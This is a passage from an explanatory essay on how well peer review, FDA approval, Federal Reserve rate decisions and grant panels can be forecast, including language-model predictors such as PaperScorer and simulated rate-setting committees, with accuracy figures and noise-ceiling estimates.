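Still, one committee's verdicts were a poor forecast of the other's. They matched for 77.0% of the papers, while always predicting "reject" would have been right for 77.3%. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, always predicting "reject" would be right 50% of the time, and one committee's verdicts would match the other's about 67% of the time. This is because it would accept 49% of the papers the other accepted and reject 85% of those the other rejected. A model that scores 67% on a balanced set therefore does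 about as well as a committee of experts who read the same papers, although the committee was not trying to predict the other's verdicts.

The committees disagreed partly because they noticed different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared the points they raised about the 2021 papers whose duplicate reviews are public. Only 40% of the general judgments and 31% of the specific criticisms had even a loose match in the other committee's reviews. When a language model checked the points against the papers, those raised by both committees were no more likely to hold up than those raised by only one. This check is imperfect because authors could fix problems before the final version was published.

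The experiments took place at NeurIPS, while most prediction studies use ICLR. *The Review Lottery* gives some reason to think the experiments' results also apply to ICLR. It uses ICLR's public scores to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers on each committee, its simulation for 2021 gives almost exactly the 23% disagreement observed at NeurIPS.

### Predicting the decision from the paper

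PaperScorer, published by Konan and colleagues in October 2026, is the most thorough attempt to predict these decisions from the paper alone. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, one to read the paper's text and the other to read images of its pages. Both versions learned only from the final decisions, not from reviews or scores.

For PaperScorer, Konan and colleagues removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements and links to code, to avoid the kind of clues that had spoiled earlier datasets. In one of those datasets, the accepted papers were final versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. Every accepted paper therefore carried its authors' names and almost no rejected paper did, so a model could get a near-perfect score without reading any science. The researchers also left out ICLR 2024, because only the final versions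 of its accepted papers were public. Even with the names masked, the image model did suspiciously well on that year's papers, apparently because adding the names had shifted the layout of the first page.

The ICLR papers are the latest anonymous versions available, which often include changes made during the rebuttal. All of them predate the verdict, so this is real forecasting, but an author deciding where to submit would not have the same information. The revisions themselves may also help predict the verdict, because authors with hopeless reviews have little reason to add experiments, and length is the simple feature most strongly associated with acceptance.

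The second dataset comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. It covers many more conferences, but arXiv does not record rejections, and most conferences don't publish them. Konan and colleagues therefore counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's official template but did not appear in that conference's proceedings. Some of these papers may never have been submitted, or may have been accepted under another title.

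The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing gets 50%.

| Model | Input | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | Page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| PaperScorer | Text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Best frontier model on each set | Page images | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| DeepReview-14B, trained on reviews | Text | 64.9% | 61.6% |
| Simple features such as length | Text | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| PaperScorer trained on the other dataset | Page images | 60.7% | 64.2% |

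PaperScorer beats the best frontier model by 2.7 points on ICLR and 9.0 on arXiv. The best frontier model on ICLR was Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, but the researchers tested significance against the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which PaperScorer clearly beat. Stronger general models have come out since, so the lead on ICLR may no longer hold.

The image model's advantage over the text model is also statistically significant. Images preserve figures, tables and layout, and a polished appearance may predict acceptance. To test how much the predictions depend on reading the words, Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into a single picture. The underlying model could then transcribe only about 30% of the text, down from about 80%, but accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. They call the role of appearance a conjecture, because some of the text remained readable.

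More elaborate methods did worse. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 to reason before answering, it got 55 to 56% on ICLR. They also had the untrained model simulate a panel, either by playing an advocate, a critic and a third role that weighed their arguments, or by taking a majority vote over five answers. Both methods changed how often the model accepted papers, but its accuracy stayed at about 50%.

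The 77% on arXiv is less convincing than the 68% on ICLR. Inferred rejections might be easier to spot than real ones if they include papers that were never good enough to submit, although wrong labels should make a dataset harder to predict. The accepted papers may also be versions uploaded after the reviews, with improvements the committee asked for. On the AAAI papers, PaperScorer was right nearly 90% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to chance. Accepted and rejected AAAI papers were equally long, so length doesn't explain the gap, but some other difference between the two sets of files might.

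The models probably didn't get their ICLR results by remembering the verdicts. Qwen2.5 probably came out before the 2025 decisions were public. GPT-5.5's training data ran to December 2025, so the researchers asked it whether it remembered the verdicts on 200 ICLR papers. Given only a title, it answered yes for 30% of the 2025 papers and 7% of the 2026 ones. Its predictions were 58% accurate on the papers it answered yes for and 65% accurate on the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

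### When the model is confident

PaperScorer's probabilities are more useful than its yes-or-no answers. The raw probabilities were slightly too confident and assumed that half of all papers are accepted. Konan and colleagues corrected both faults with one formula:

chance of acceptance = σ(ℓ/τ + log(π / (1 − π)))

Here ℓ is the model's log-odds of acceptance, τ is a number above 1 that reduces overconfidence, π is the conference's acceptance rate, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate of about 31%, a 50% prediction on the balanced set becomes a 31% chance of acceptance, and an 80% prediction becomes about 64%.

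After the correction, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies was about three percentage points on the balanced ICLR set and two at the real acceptance rate. About a third of the ICLR papers got a prediction with at least 70% confidence, and nearly 80% of those predictions were right. Accuracy on the other two-thirds works out to a little over 60%.

At the real acceptance rate, PaperScorer got 65.6% of ICLR decisions right, less than the 69% that always predicting "reject" would get. This is mostly because it predicts "accept" for any paper whose estimated chance of acceptance is above the average of 31%. That threshold is sensible for finding promising papers but not for getting the most verdicts right. With a threshold of 50%, it would do at least as well as always predicting "reject" if its probabilities are accurate.

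The models erred most on papers that divided the reviewers or failed to excite them. All the models did best on papers with the lowest human ratings and were near chance on those in the middle. PaperScorer also did well on the highest-rated papers, where GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly. The general models seem better at identifying weak papers than outstanding ones. Users can't simply set the middle papers aside, because the ratings aren't known in advance, but a model's confidence gives some indication of when its prediction may be wrong.

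Accuracy also varies by year. The image model was right on 70.9% of papers from 2025 and 66.5% of those from 2026, when ICLR cut the rebuttal stage short and stopped reviewers from raising their scores. The average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were closer together in 2026 than in any other year in the data, so the two groups were harder to tell apart.

### How high could accuracy go?

The NeurIPS experiment makes it possible to estimate the noise ceiling. Let p again be the chance that a random committee accepts a given paper. Konan and colleagues start from an acceptance rate of 26% and a disagreement rate of 23%:

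E[p] = 0.26

E[2p(1 − p)] = 2E[p] − 2E[p²] = 0.23

E[p²] = (0.52 − 0.23) / 2 = 0.145

If p is the chance that a committee accepts a given paper, then the average of p² over all papers, E[p²], is the chance that two committees both accept a randomly chosen paper. Subtracting 0.26², the square of the average p, gives the variance of p, about 0.077.

To estimate a ceiling from these figures, the researchers assume that p follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The fitted curve has parameters of about 0.39 and 1.10, which puts many papers near p = 0 and spreads the rest thinly up to 1. The average of max(p, 1 − p) under this curve is 83.3%, which is the ceiling at the natural acceptance rate.

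Accepted papers are more common in a balanced test set than in reality, so the best rule there is to predict "accept" whenever p is above the average of 0.26. This rule is right 80.2% of the time. PaperScorer's skill score on ICLR is 0.37 and a perfect predictor's would be 0.60, so by this estimate PaperScorer makes about three-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing.

There is much less room for improvement at the natural acceptance rate, where always predicting "reject" is right 74% of the time. Even a predictor at the 83.3% ceiling would have a skill score of only 0.36.

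Konan and colleagues call the estimate loose, and there are several reasons to agree. It uses an acceptance rate of 26%, but the two committees in the experiment accepted an average of 22.7% of the papers. The committees accepted the same 99 of the 882 papers, so the observed value of E[p²] is 0.112 rather than 0.145. With these figures, the natural-rate ceiling stays at 83% but the balanced one falls to 79%.

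The assumed shape of the curve matters more, because a disagreement rate of 23% is consistent with a natural-rate ceiling anywhere from 77% to 87%, depending on how p varies between papers. The disagreement rate itself is known only to within about three points either way. These figures all come from one conference in 2021, while PaperScorer's test papers went through ICLR in 2025 and 2026, when some reviewers were using AI. The 77.5% on arXiv is so close to the estimated ceiling that the ceiling may be too low for that dataset, or the dataset's inferred rejections may be unusually easy to predict.

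### Predicting from reviews and scores

Many earlier studies predicted decisions from the reviews, which is much easier than predicting them from the paper alone. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) used ICLR papers from 2022 to 2024 to predict the 2025 decisions. A rule that accepts any paper with an average review score above 5.8 was right 90.65% of the time. The best machine-learning model, using the same scores, reached 91.0%.

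Predicting decisions from these scores is more like guessing a jury's verdict from its first ballot than from the trial, because the scores are close to being votes. Kargaran and colleagues explain that ICLR's website shows only the final scores, which reviewers have already adjusted after reading the rebuttals and each other's reviews. A forecaster with only the original scores would miss all the movement described above.

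Wen's accuracy is also higher because Wen counted papers as rejections if their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Authors are most likely to withdraw when their scores are poor, so these cases are easy to predict. Konan and colleagues excluded them.

| Forecast based on | Accuracy | Always "reject" | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other committee's verdict, NeurIPS 2021 | 77.0% | 77.3% | −0.01 |
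| PaperScorer, ICLR at the natural rate | 65.6% | 69% | −0.10 |
| Text of the reviews, ICLR 2025, best model | 81% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Average final score, ICLR 2025 | 90.65% | 68% | 0.71 |

The text of the reviews predicted decisions less accurately than the scores did. GPT-5 got 86% from the scores alone, while the best result from the text was 81%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro got when given only the weaknesses that the reviewers listed. Wen attributes this to politeness, since even the reviews of rejected papers contained more positive words than negative ones. None of the language models beat the simple rule. Their results are all whole percentages, which suggests that Wen tested them on only about 100 papers, so small differences between them mean little.

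Reviewers' scores are poor predictors of decisions on the same papers that PaperScorer gets wrong. Wen found that accuracy fell to about 50% when reviewers' scores conflicted. Rejected papers that looked acceptable often had fairly good scores apart from one very low one, as if a single reviewer had vetoed them. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found a similar pattern among papers with high average scores, where the rejected ones had more varied scores. They also found that, among papers averaging between 5 and 6, ICLR accepted 35% of those with mostly positive comments and 19% of those with mostly negative ones, so the comments contain some information that the average score leaves out. The reviewers' stated confidence made no difference.

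### AI models as reviewers

A different approach is to have a language model review the paper as a human would, then compare its scores with those of human reviewers. The results depend heavily on how researchers compare them.

*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study mainly of how wording sways AI reviewers, also compared three models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. For each paper, it set aside one human reviewer and measured how close that reviewer and the models came to the average of the other human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, the humans 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

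This does not mean that Claude judges papers better than a human reviewer, because a reviewer can do well on this measure by avoiding extreme scores. The same was true of the models that matched the average sentence of a group of judges. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested six models on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, and compared them with a baseline that gave every paper 2.5 on the five-point scale. The baseline missed the human average by 0.68 points. Every model did worse when its results were averaged over five prompts. With a well-chosen prompt, the best model missed by 0.65.

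Hatzel and colleagues also report that the models' scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.39, compared with 0.26 between two human reviewers of the same paper. But they compared each model with whichever human review was closest to it, which gives the model an advantage. Most rejected papers had only one review, so there was no closest one to choose, and the best correlation for rejected papers was 0.27. Human reviewers' scores for rejected papers correlated with each other at 0.41, although only 26 of those papers had enough reviews to measure this.

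Some models barely distinguish between papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average score of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Two older open models, which read only the text, gave all three groups average scores between 7.0 and 7.2. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human average, while another's had no correlation with it.

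A model's scores are useful for forecasting verdicts if accepted papers get higher scores than rejected ones. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Konan and colleagues got the same figure for the same model in a separate test, and 74% for PaperScorer. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three current models each rated accepted papers above rejected ones on average, but could not tell the papers that ICLR chose for talks from those it accepted only as posters. The choice of talks may depend on the conference's programme as much as on the quality of the papers.

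*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a higher accuracy, 73.7% on 100 papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. But the rejected papers in its sample all had human scores of 4 or less, and the accepted ones 6 or more. The sample therefore excludes the papers in between, whose verdicts every model predicts least accurately.

AI reviewers are more consistent than human ones. *APRES* (2026) treated each model as a committee that accepts the top quarter of papers, and found that these committees disagreed with each other less often than human committees at NeurIPS did. Models from the same company agreed most. This consistency doesn't make the models better forecasters, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Consistency also doesn't help a model predict a verdict that depends on which humans review the paper.

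Konan and colleagues had Claude review 500 ICLR papers, 30% of which had been accepted, with and without PaperScorer's prediction. With the prediction, Claude's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, only slightly better than PaperScorer alone (69.6%) or always predicting "reject" (70%). Most of the improvement came from Claude changing "accept" to "reject".

AAAI has piloted AI reviews at a real conference, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Hatzel and colleagues say that authors and human reviewers both viewed the AI reviews favourably, but point out that people can find a review helpful even if its verdict would have differed from the committee's.

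### Journals in other fields

Nearly all of this evidence comes from computer science, where conferences publish their reviews and run experiments on their own review process. Evidence from other fields is older and mostly concerns how consistent reviewers are, which limits how well anyone could predict their verdicts.

*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes two well-known studies of peer review. In 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the psychology journals that had already published them, replacing the authors' prestigious institutions with invented ones of low status. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for serious flaws in method. In 2000, Rothwell and Martyn found that reviewers in clinical neuroscience agreed with each other hardly more often than they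 would have by chance.

The psychology experiment was very small, and it changed the submissions as well as the reviewers. Some of the rejections may reflect a bias against unknown institutions, which a forecaster could learn and use. At journals that reject most submissions, several of the nine papers would also have been rejected the second time even if the reviewers were moderately consistent. The NeurIPS experiments avoid both problems because the two committees received the same papers, and there were enough papers to separate disagreement from the ordinary rejection rate.

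## Drug regulators and central bank committees

Reviewers' scores predict a conference's decisions well because the area chairs rely on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can go on sale, also seeks advice on some drugs from a committee of outside experts, which discusses the drug in public and votes on it. The agency's officials then decide, and they don't have to follow the vote.

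A drug can succeed or fail in its clinical trials, in the advisory committee's vote and in the FDA's final decision. A forecast of one of these outcomes can be a poor guide to the others. For example, the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The committee voted on a new drug at 219 of them, with 149 votes in favour, 66 against and four ties. The table shows how well these votes, excluding the ties, predicted the FDA's decisions. The second row also excludes eight votes that a later vote replaced.

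| Decision measured | Matched the vote | Always "approve" | Skill of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 185 of 215 (86%) | 135 of 215 (63%) | 0.63 |
| By November 2022 | 182 of 207 (88%) | 162 of 207 (78%) | 0.44 |

Over the longer period, the votes matched slightly more decisions but had less predictive skill, because the FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. The median wait for those approvals was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a vote in favour, and new evidence may have emerged in the meantime. The FDA held a second committee vote on only eight drugs and approved all eight.

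A forecast of approval needs a deadline, because the agency may approve a drug more than a year after the committee backs it. One year after the vote, the agency's decision differed from the committee's in 30 cases. In 22 of these, the committee had backed a drug that the agency had not yet approved. The agency later approved most of these drugs, and by November 2022 only five drugs with a favourable vote still lacked approval. In the other eight cases, the agency had approved a drug that the committee voted against.

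Daval and colleagues suggest three reasons for the close match: the advisers persuade the agency, they correctly guess what it was going to do, or the agency arranges the meeting to favour the decision it wants. The agency could arrange a meeting through its choice of temporary members, who made up half the participants in the 88 meetings covered by *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's decision 87.5% of the time, and the permanent members' did so 80.7% of the time. If the agency were using temporary members this way, we would expect their recommendations to match more often, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

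Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agency probably keeps the committees for its harder cases. If so, 63% is too low a baseline for filed applications in general.

### Predicting approval from trial data

Investors and drug companies want a forecast years before any committee meets. For *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, Lo, Siah and Wong (2017) trained models on several thousand drug-disease pairs from 2003 to 2015, with more than 140 facts about each. The most useful were the trials' results, status, length and speed of enrollment, whether the drug was already approved for another disease, and the company's track record. Many records were incomplete. The researchers estimated the missing values because discarding those records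 would have biased the results.

The models scored an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.78 for drugs in phase 2, the middle stage of testing, and 0.81 for drugs in phase 3, the large final trials. AUC, the measure on which PaperScorer got 0.74, is here the chance that a model ranks an approved drug above an unapproved one. Guessing gives 0.5.

The committee votes would score 0.83 at one year, counting ties in the ranking as half. A single yes-or-no vote therefore separates approvals from refusals about as well as 140 facts about a drug in phase 3. But the two tests cover different drugs, and the advisers vote after the evidence is complete.

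These models mostly predict whether a drug will work rather than what the FDA will decide. Suppose 60 of 100 drugs succeed in their final trials, companies seek approval for only those 60, and the FDA approves 54. A model that predicted every trial result correctly but had no information about the FDA would correctly predict the approval outcome for 94 of the 100 drugs. Among the 60 applications, it would do no better than always predicting approval.

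Later models improved on these scores. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition run with the drug company Novartis. The two winning teams reached 0.88 and 0.84, against 0.78 for the earlier MIT model. The gain came from new data as well as better algorithms.

There seems to be little published evidence on how well language models predict the agency's decisions on filed applications. The advisory meetings would make a good test, because they are public and take place before the decision. A model could forecast the decision from the meeting material, and researchers could compare its accuracy with the 63% baseline and the committee vote's 86%. Finding enough cases that the model has not already seen would be difficult, since the committees held only eight meetings on new drugs in 2021.

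### Why interest rate decisions are easy to forecast

The FDA's decisions are predictable partly because the agency has to judge each drug's trial results against legal standards of safety and effectiveness. Those standards leave room for judgment, as the FDA's decision on aducanumab showed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, describes the agency as strategic about when it seeks outside advice. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has more freedom, and its decisions have been easy to forecast largely because it chose to signal them in advance.

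The Fed's rate-setting committee has 12 voting members: seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. It has eight scheduled meetings a year. At most of them it leaves its main interest rate unchanged or moves it by a quarter of a percentage point (25 basis points).

In the early 1990s the Fed's rate-setting committee did not announce its decisions. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, recounts that its first public statement, in February 1994, announced a rate rise that investors had not expected, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day. Later chairs added press conferences and guidance about the next moves, because the Fed controls only a short-term rate, while mortgages and business loans depend on longer-term rates. Those rates reflect what investors expect, so they can move before the Fed acts if it signals a rise.

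Futures prices then show what investors expect. A federal funds futures contract is a bet on the average short-term rate over a month, so when a meeting falls partway through the month, the price mixes the old rate with the expected new one. *Green Shields* (2025), a paper on sustainable investing, gives the formula, which without a small term for risk is:

futures rate = (d / D) × old rate + ((D − d) / D) × expected new rate

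Here d is the day of the announcement and D is the number of days in the month. Suppose the committee announces on day 12 of a 30-day month, the rate so far has been 3.60%, and the futures rate is 3.70%. The expected new rate is then about 3.77%, two-thirds of the way to a quarter-point rise. If the only plausible outcomes are no change and a quarter-point rise, investors see about a 67% chance of a rise.

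Prediction markets, where people bet directly on each outcome, can be even more accurate. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) studied Kalshi, one of the largest. Fortune (2026) reports that they found its median and most likely outcomes, taken the day before each meeting they examined, were always right, a significant improvement on the futures. Part of that advantage may come from how each market states its forecast. If there is a 20% chance of a quarter-point cut and an 80% chance of no change, the futures imply a cut of five basis points, which the committee would never make, while the most likely outcome is no change.

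### Simulating the committee

A language model can forecast the Fed's decisions by repeating public signals. In an example from *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, a model predicted a quarter-point cut in autumn 2025. Its main reasons were that the Fed's projections implied two such cuts by the end of the year and that market prices implied almost exactly the same. The forecast was sensible but added little to what traders already knew.

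Other researchers have tried to simulate the meeting. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used language models to play the members in a five-stage meeting. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), the models studied economic reports, debated the options and voted. The paper reports 93.75% accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of them, and a rule that repeated the direction of the previous decision would have been right at 12. One of the models was also given futures prices, so the result doesn't show that the simulation added any information to what was already in market prices.

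*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated the Fed's July 2025 meeting and got a rate of 4.42%, inside its target range of 4.25% to 4.50%. The 2026 version is the most thorough simulation, covering 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Copies of GPT-4o play the members. Each is given a biography, known policy leanings, the economic data available at the time, and the previous decision and statement. The simulated members discuss the economy, then say which rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate, which passes unless a majority dissents.

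The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change.

| Method | Correct direction | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 90.8% | 0.73 |
| Same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 93.1% | 0.80 |
| Always "no change" | 66.1% | 0 |
| Taylor rule | 28.4% | −1.11 |

The simulated discussion did not improve the forecast. A formula that combined the members' initial opinions predicted direction slightly better than the discussion did, which fits the evidence from simulated juries. The discussion mainly made the members agree. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed either the opening round on the economy or the chair's introduction, dissent rose by about 40%.

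The Taylor rule is a formula that calculates an interest rate from economic conditions such as inflation. It predicted the right direction at 49 of the 74 meetings where the Fed changed the rate, but it predicted no change at only 13 of the 144 where the Fed held the rate steady. The formula's result changes with every new set of figures, while the committee usually waits. This suggests that economic data alone don't predict the timing of decisions well, although a better formula might do more with them. The simulation is also given the previous statement, in which the committee often hinted at its next decision.

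The simulation's advantage is much smaller in recent years. It correctly predicted 18 of the 23 decisions from September 2023 to June 2026, while the blind rule of always predicting no change got 17 right. The largest errors in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation came when the Fed moved rates by unusually large amounts, as in March 2020 and during 2022. The simulation usually predicted the right direction but too small a change.

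Memory could explain part of the earlier success. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o directly, it recalled the decision for 97% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation did not use this knowledge, because its average error was almost the same for meetings before the model's training ended in October 2023 (8.2 basis points) as for later ones (9.1 basis points). Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall.

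The evidence on direction is less reassuring, because accuracy fell from 92% at the earlier meetings to 78% at the 23 most recent. Chance alone would produce a drop this large only about one time in twenty. But the simulation did almost as badly between 2015 and 2019, well before the training cutoff, so recent meetings may just be harder to predict.

A model can also use its memory without recalling a particular decision. In an example from *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Kimi K2 forecast the Fed's rate a year ahead. Given the real date, November 2008, it forecast 0%, which proved correct. Given a fake date, it forecast 2.5%. These are single answers, but they show how a date can change a forecast. Kazinnik and Sinclair's check might not detect this use of memory, because a model that vaguely remembers the financial crisis could still get the size of a particular cut wrong.

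### Does any model beat the market?

None of these studies shows a language model beating the futures price. Kazinnik and Sinclair compare their simulation with simple rules but not with futures, and Hou and colleagues use futures as an input. The prediction market has a perfect record on the day before a meeting, which leaves almost no room for improvement. To add value, a model would have to forecast better than the market price on the same date, weeks or months before the meeting.

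The few forecasts that Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded in advance did poorly. On 10 April 2026 they predicted an interest rate cut at the April meeting and a rise in June, but the committee left rates unchanged both times. They later corrected the simulation's prompts, and the new version got both decisions right, but the outcomes were already known by then.

Their paper, dated 12 July, also in effect forecasts the meeting at the end of that month. To set a starting point for an experiment on political pressure, they ran the simulation on early July data. It produced a rate of 3.81%, which counts as a rise under their definition. The committee again made no change, but by October it had raised the rate by a quarter point. The forecast was therefore right about the direction but too early, and a trader would have lost money on it. Many of the simulation's errors in the historical test were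 of this kind.

Since July, the plan has been to publish each forecast five to seven days before the meeting, alongside the prices on two prediction markets. This is the right comparison, but it adds only four meetings by the end of 2026. If the markets predict all four correctly, the simulation can at best match them.

### Predicting who will dissent

Members of the Fed committee vote against the decision much less often than Supreme Court justices do. Kazinnik and Sinclair put the historical dissent rate at roughly 4% to 8% of votes, so a forecaster who always predicts unanimity would get about 92% to 96% of votes right but miss every dissent. Members disagree more often than they dissent, because a member who would prefer a slightly different interest rate usually still supports the chair's proposal.

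The simulation can't predict how common dissent will be, because Kazinnik and Sinclair set its threshold for dissent to match the historical frequency. Its predictions of who will dissent and why can still be wrong. In their main scenario for 2026, the most frequent dissenters were Neel Kashkari and Christopher Waller, who both wanted lower rates. *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the vote at the real July meeting was 9–3. Kashkari dissented, but he wanted a higher rate, as did Beth Hammack and Lorie Logan.

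The scenario used data from March and assumed that an oil shock would fade, so it is not a fair forecast for July. A table in the same paper, apparently from an earlier version of the simulation, shows Logan and Hammack dissenting most often in favour of higher rates, which is closer to what happened. But the votes at the October meeting again did not match the simulated members' profiles. Gioino (2026) reports in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* that Hammack and Lisa Cook both voted for a rise. The simulation had treated Cook as one of the members most inclined to cut, but fixed descriptions of people's leanings go out of date when inflation changes what they want.

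The July decision matched expectations, although Rosenberg and Rainey describe considerable speculation about a surprise rise. Investors could therefore predict the decision even though the members were openly divided. Futures prices do not help predict the votes, because they give the same expected rate whether the committee is unanimous or split.

### A chair who stops signalling

In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, replacing Jerome Powell with Kevin Warsh as chair made almost no difference to the interest rate. Swapping four of the 12 members for others with strong views moved the year-end rate by up to 1.68 percentage points in a scenario of high inflation and rising unemployment. But the simulation did not measure how the chair affects the committee's predictability, which Warsh set out to change as soon as he took over.

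At his first press conference, in June 2026, Warsh confirmed that the Fed would no longer give guidance about its next moves. Rugaber explains that Warsh thinks markets have become too dependent on this guidance. Warsh wants investors to form their own view of the economy so that the Fed can learn from market prices. If investors follow the Fed's guidance, those prices mostly reflect what the Fed has already announced.

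Critics accept some of this but see costs. The economist David Andolfatto told Rugaber that unexpected events can easily overturn guidance, but that the Fed should replace it with a plan for how it will respond to such events. People could then predict its decisions from the state of the economy instead of from its hints. George Pearkes, a market strategist, expected less guidance to cause larger price swings and perhaps raise mortgage rates by a quarter point.

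Warsh is also reducing the number of rate decisions to forecast. Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reports that some meetings will now be about strategy, with no decision on rates.

He can't stop the other members from speaking, though. Pearkes predicted that investors would pay more attention to their speeches, and members have continued to give clues. When the committee left rates unchanged in October, Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, noted that officials had signalled a possible further rise by the end of the year. In November, EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reported that the minutes of the October meeting showed broad support for higher rates, and that Waller had publicly backed a possible quarter-point rise in December without ruling out a larger one.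 A forecaster can still use these statements, but has to judge how many other members agree.

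## Grants and prizes

Research funders and prize committees choose a few winners from many entries. Between 1999 and 2006, the American Institute of Biological Sciences received 2,063 grant applications, of which 227 (11%) succeeded, according to *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*

Accuracy is a misleading measure when a panel selects few of its candidates. If a funder supports 10 of 100 applications, a forecaster who predicts that all of them will be rejected is right 90% of the time but identifies no winners. A second forecaster who picks ten applications, four of which win, finds four times as many winners as expected by chance. Yet the second forecaster's accuracy is only 88%, because six of the picks were wrong and six winners were missed.

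A better measure is precision among the top-ranked, which is the share of a forecaster's highest-ranked entries that the panel chose. If the second forecaster above names as many entries as there are awards, its precision is 40%. Random picks would have a precision of 10%, the same as the funding rate. A forecaster that picks winners this way is more accurate than one that always predicts "no" only if more than half of its picks are right.

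### How well grant reviewers agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends each application to about three scientists, who score it and then discuss it with a larger panel. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment in which four panels modeled on the NIH's reviewed overlapping selections from the same 25 applications. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

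Individual reviewers hardly agreed, with an alpha of 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, because members had persuaded each other and each panel had settled on different views. Members spent part of the discussion telling each other what a given score should mean. The panels that did this most also converged most, although four panels are too few to establish a pattern. Someone who heard a panel's discussion could probably have predicted its scores, but the application alone would have been little help.

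Other studies report reliability, the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of reviewers who read the same applications. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used reviews that 412 scientists wrote of 48 NIH proposals, about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimate that reliability is 0.2 with three reviewers and that it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they can count a scientist's past grants and papers.

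Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found higher reliability in nearly 90,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average score. Specialists in an application's field disagreed with each other more than general panel members did. Adjusting for how strict each reviewer usually was reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so a forecaster would gain little from knowing which reviewers were harsh. Knowing what kinds of project each reviewer likes might help more, but that would take a long record of their reviews.

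These figures depend heavily on the mix of applications. All of Forscher and colleagues' proposals eventually won NIH funding, half of them only after revision, so the differences between them were small. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several earlier studies also used only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and that an analysis of the full range found a reliability of about 0.6. As with conference papers, predicting that a weak application will fail is easier than predicting which of the strong ones will win.

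Reviewers can agree closely on scores even when reliability is low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union funding scheme, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. If nearly every proposal gets a similar mark, reviewers can give close scores and still rank the proposals differently. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest disagreements and the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

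### The ceiling on picking winners

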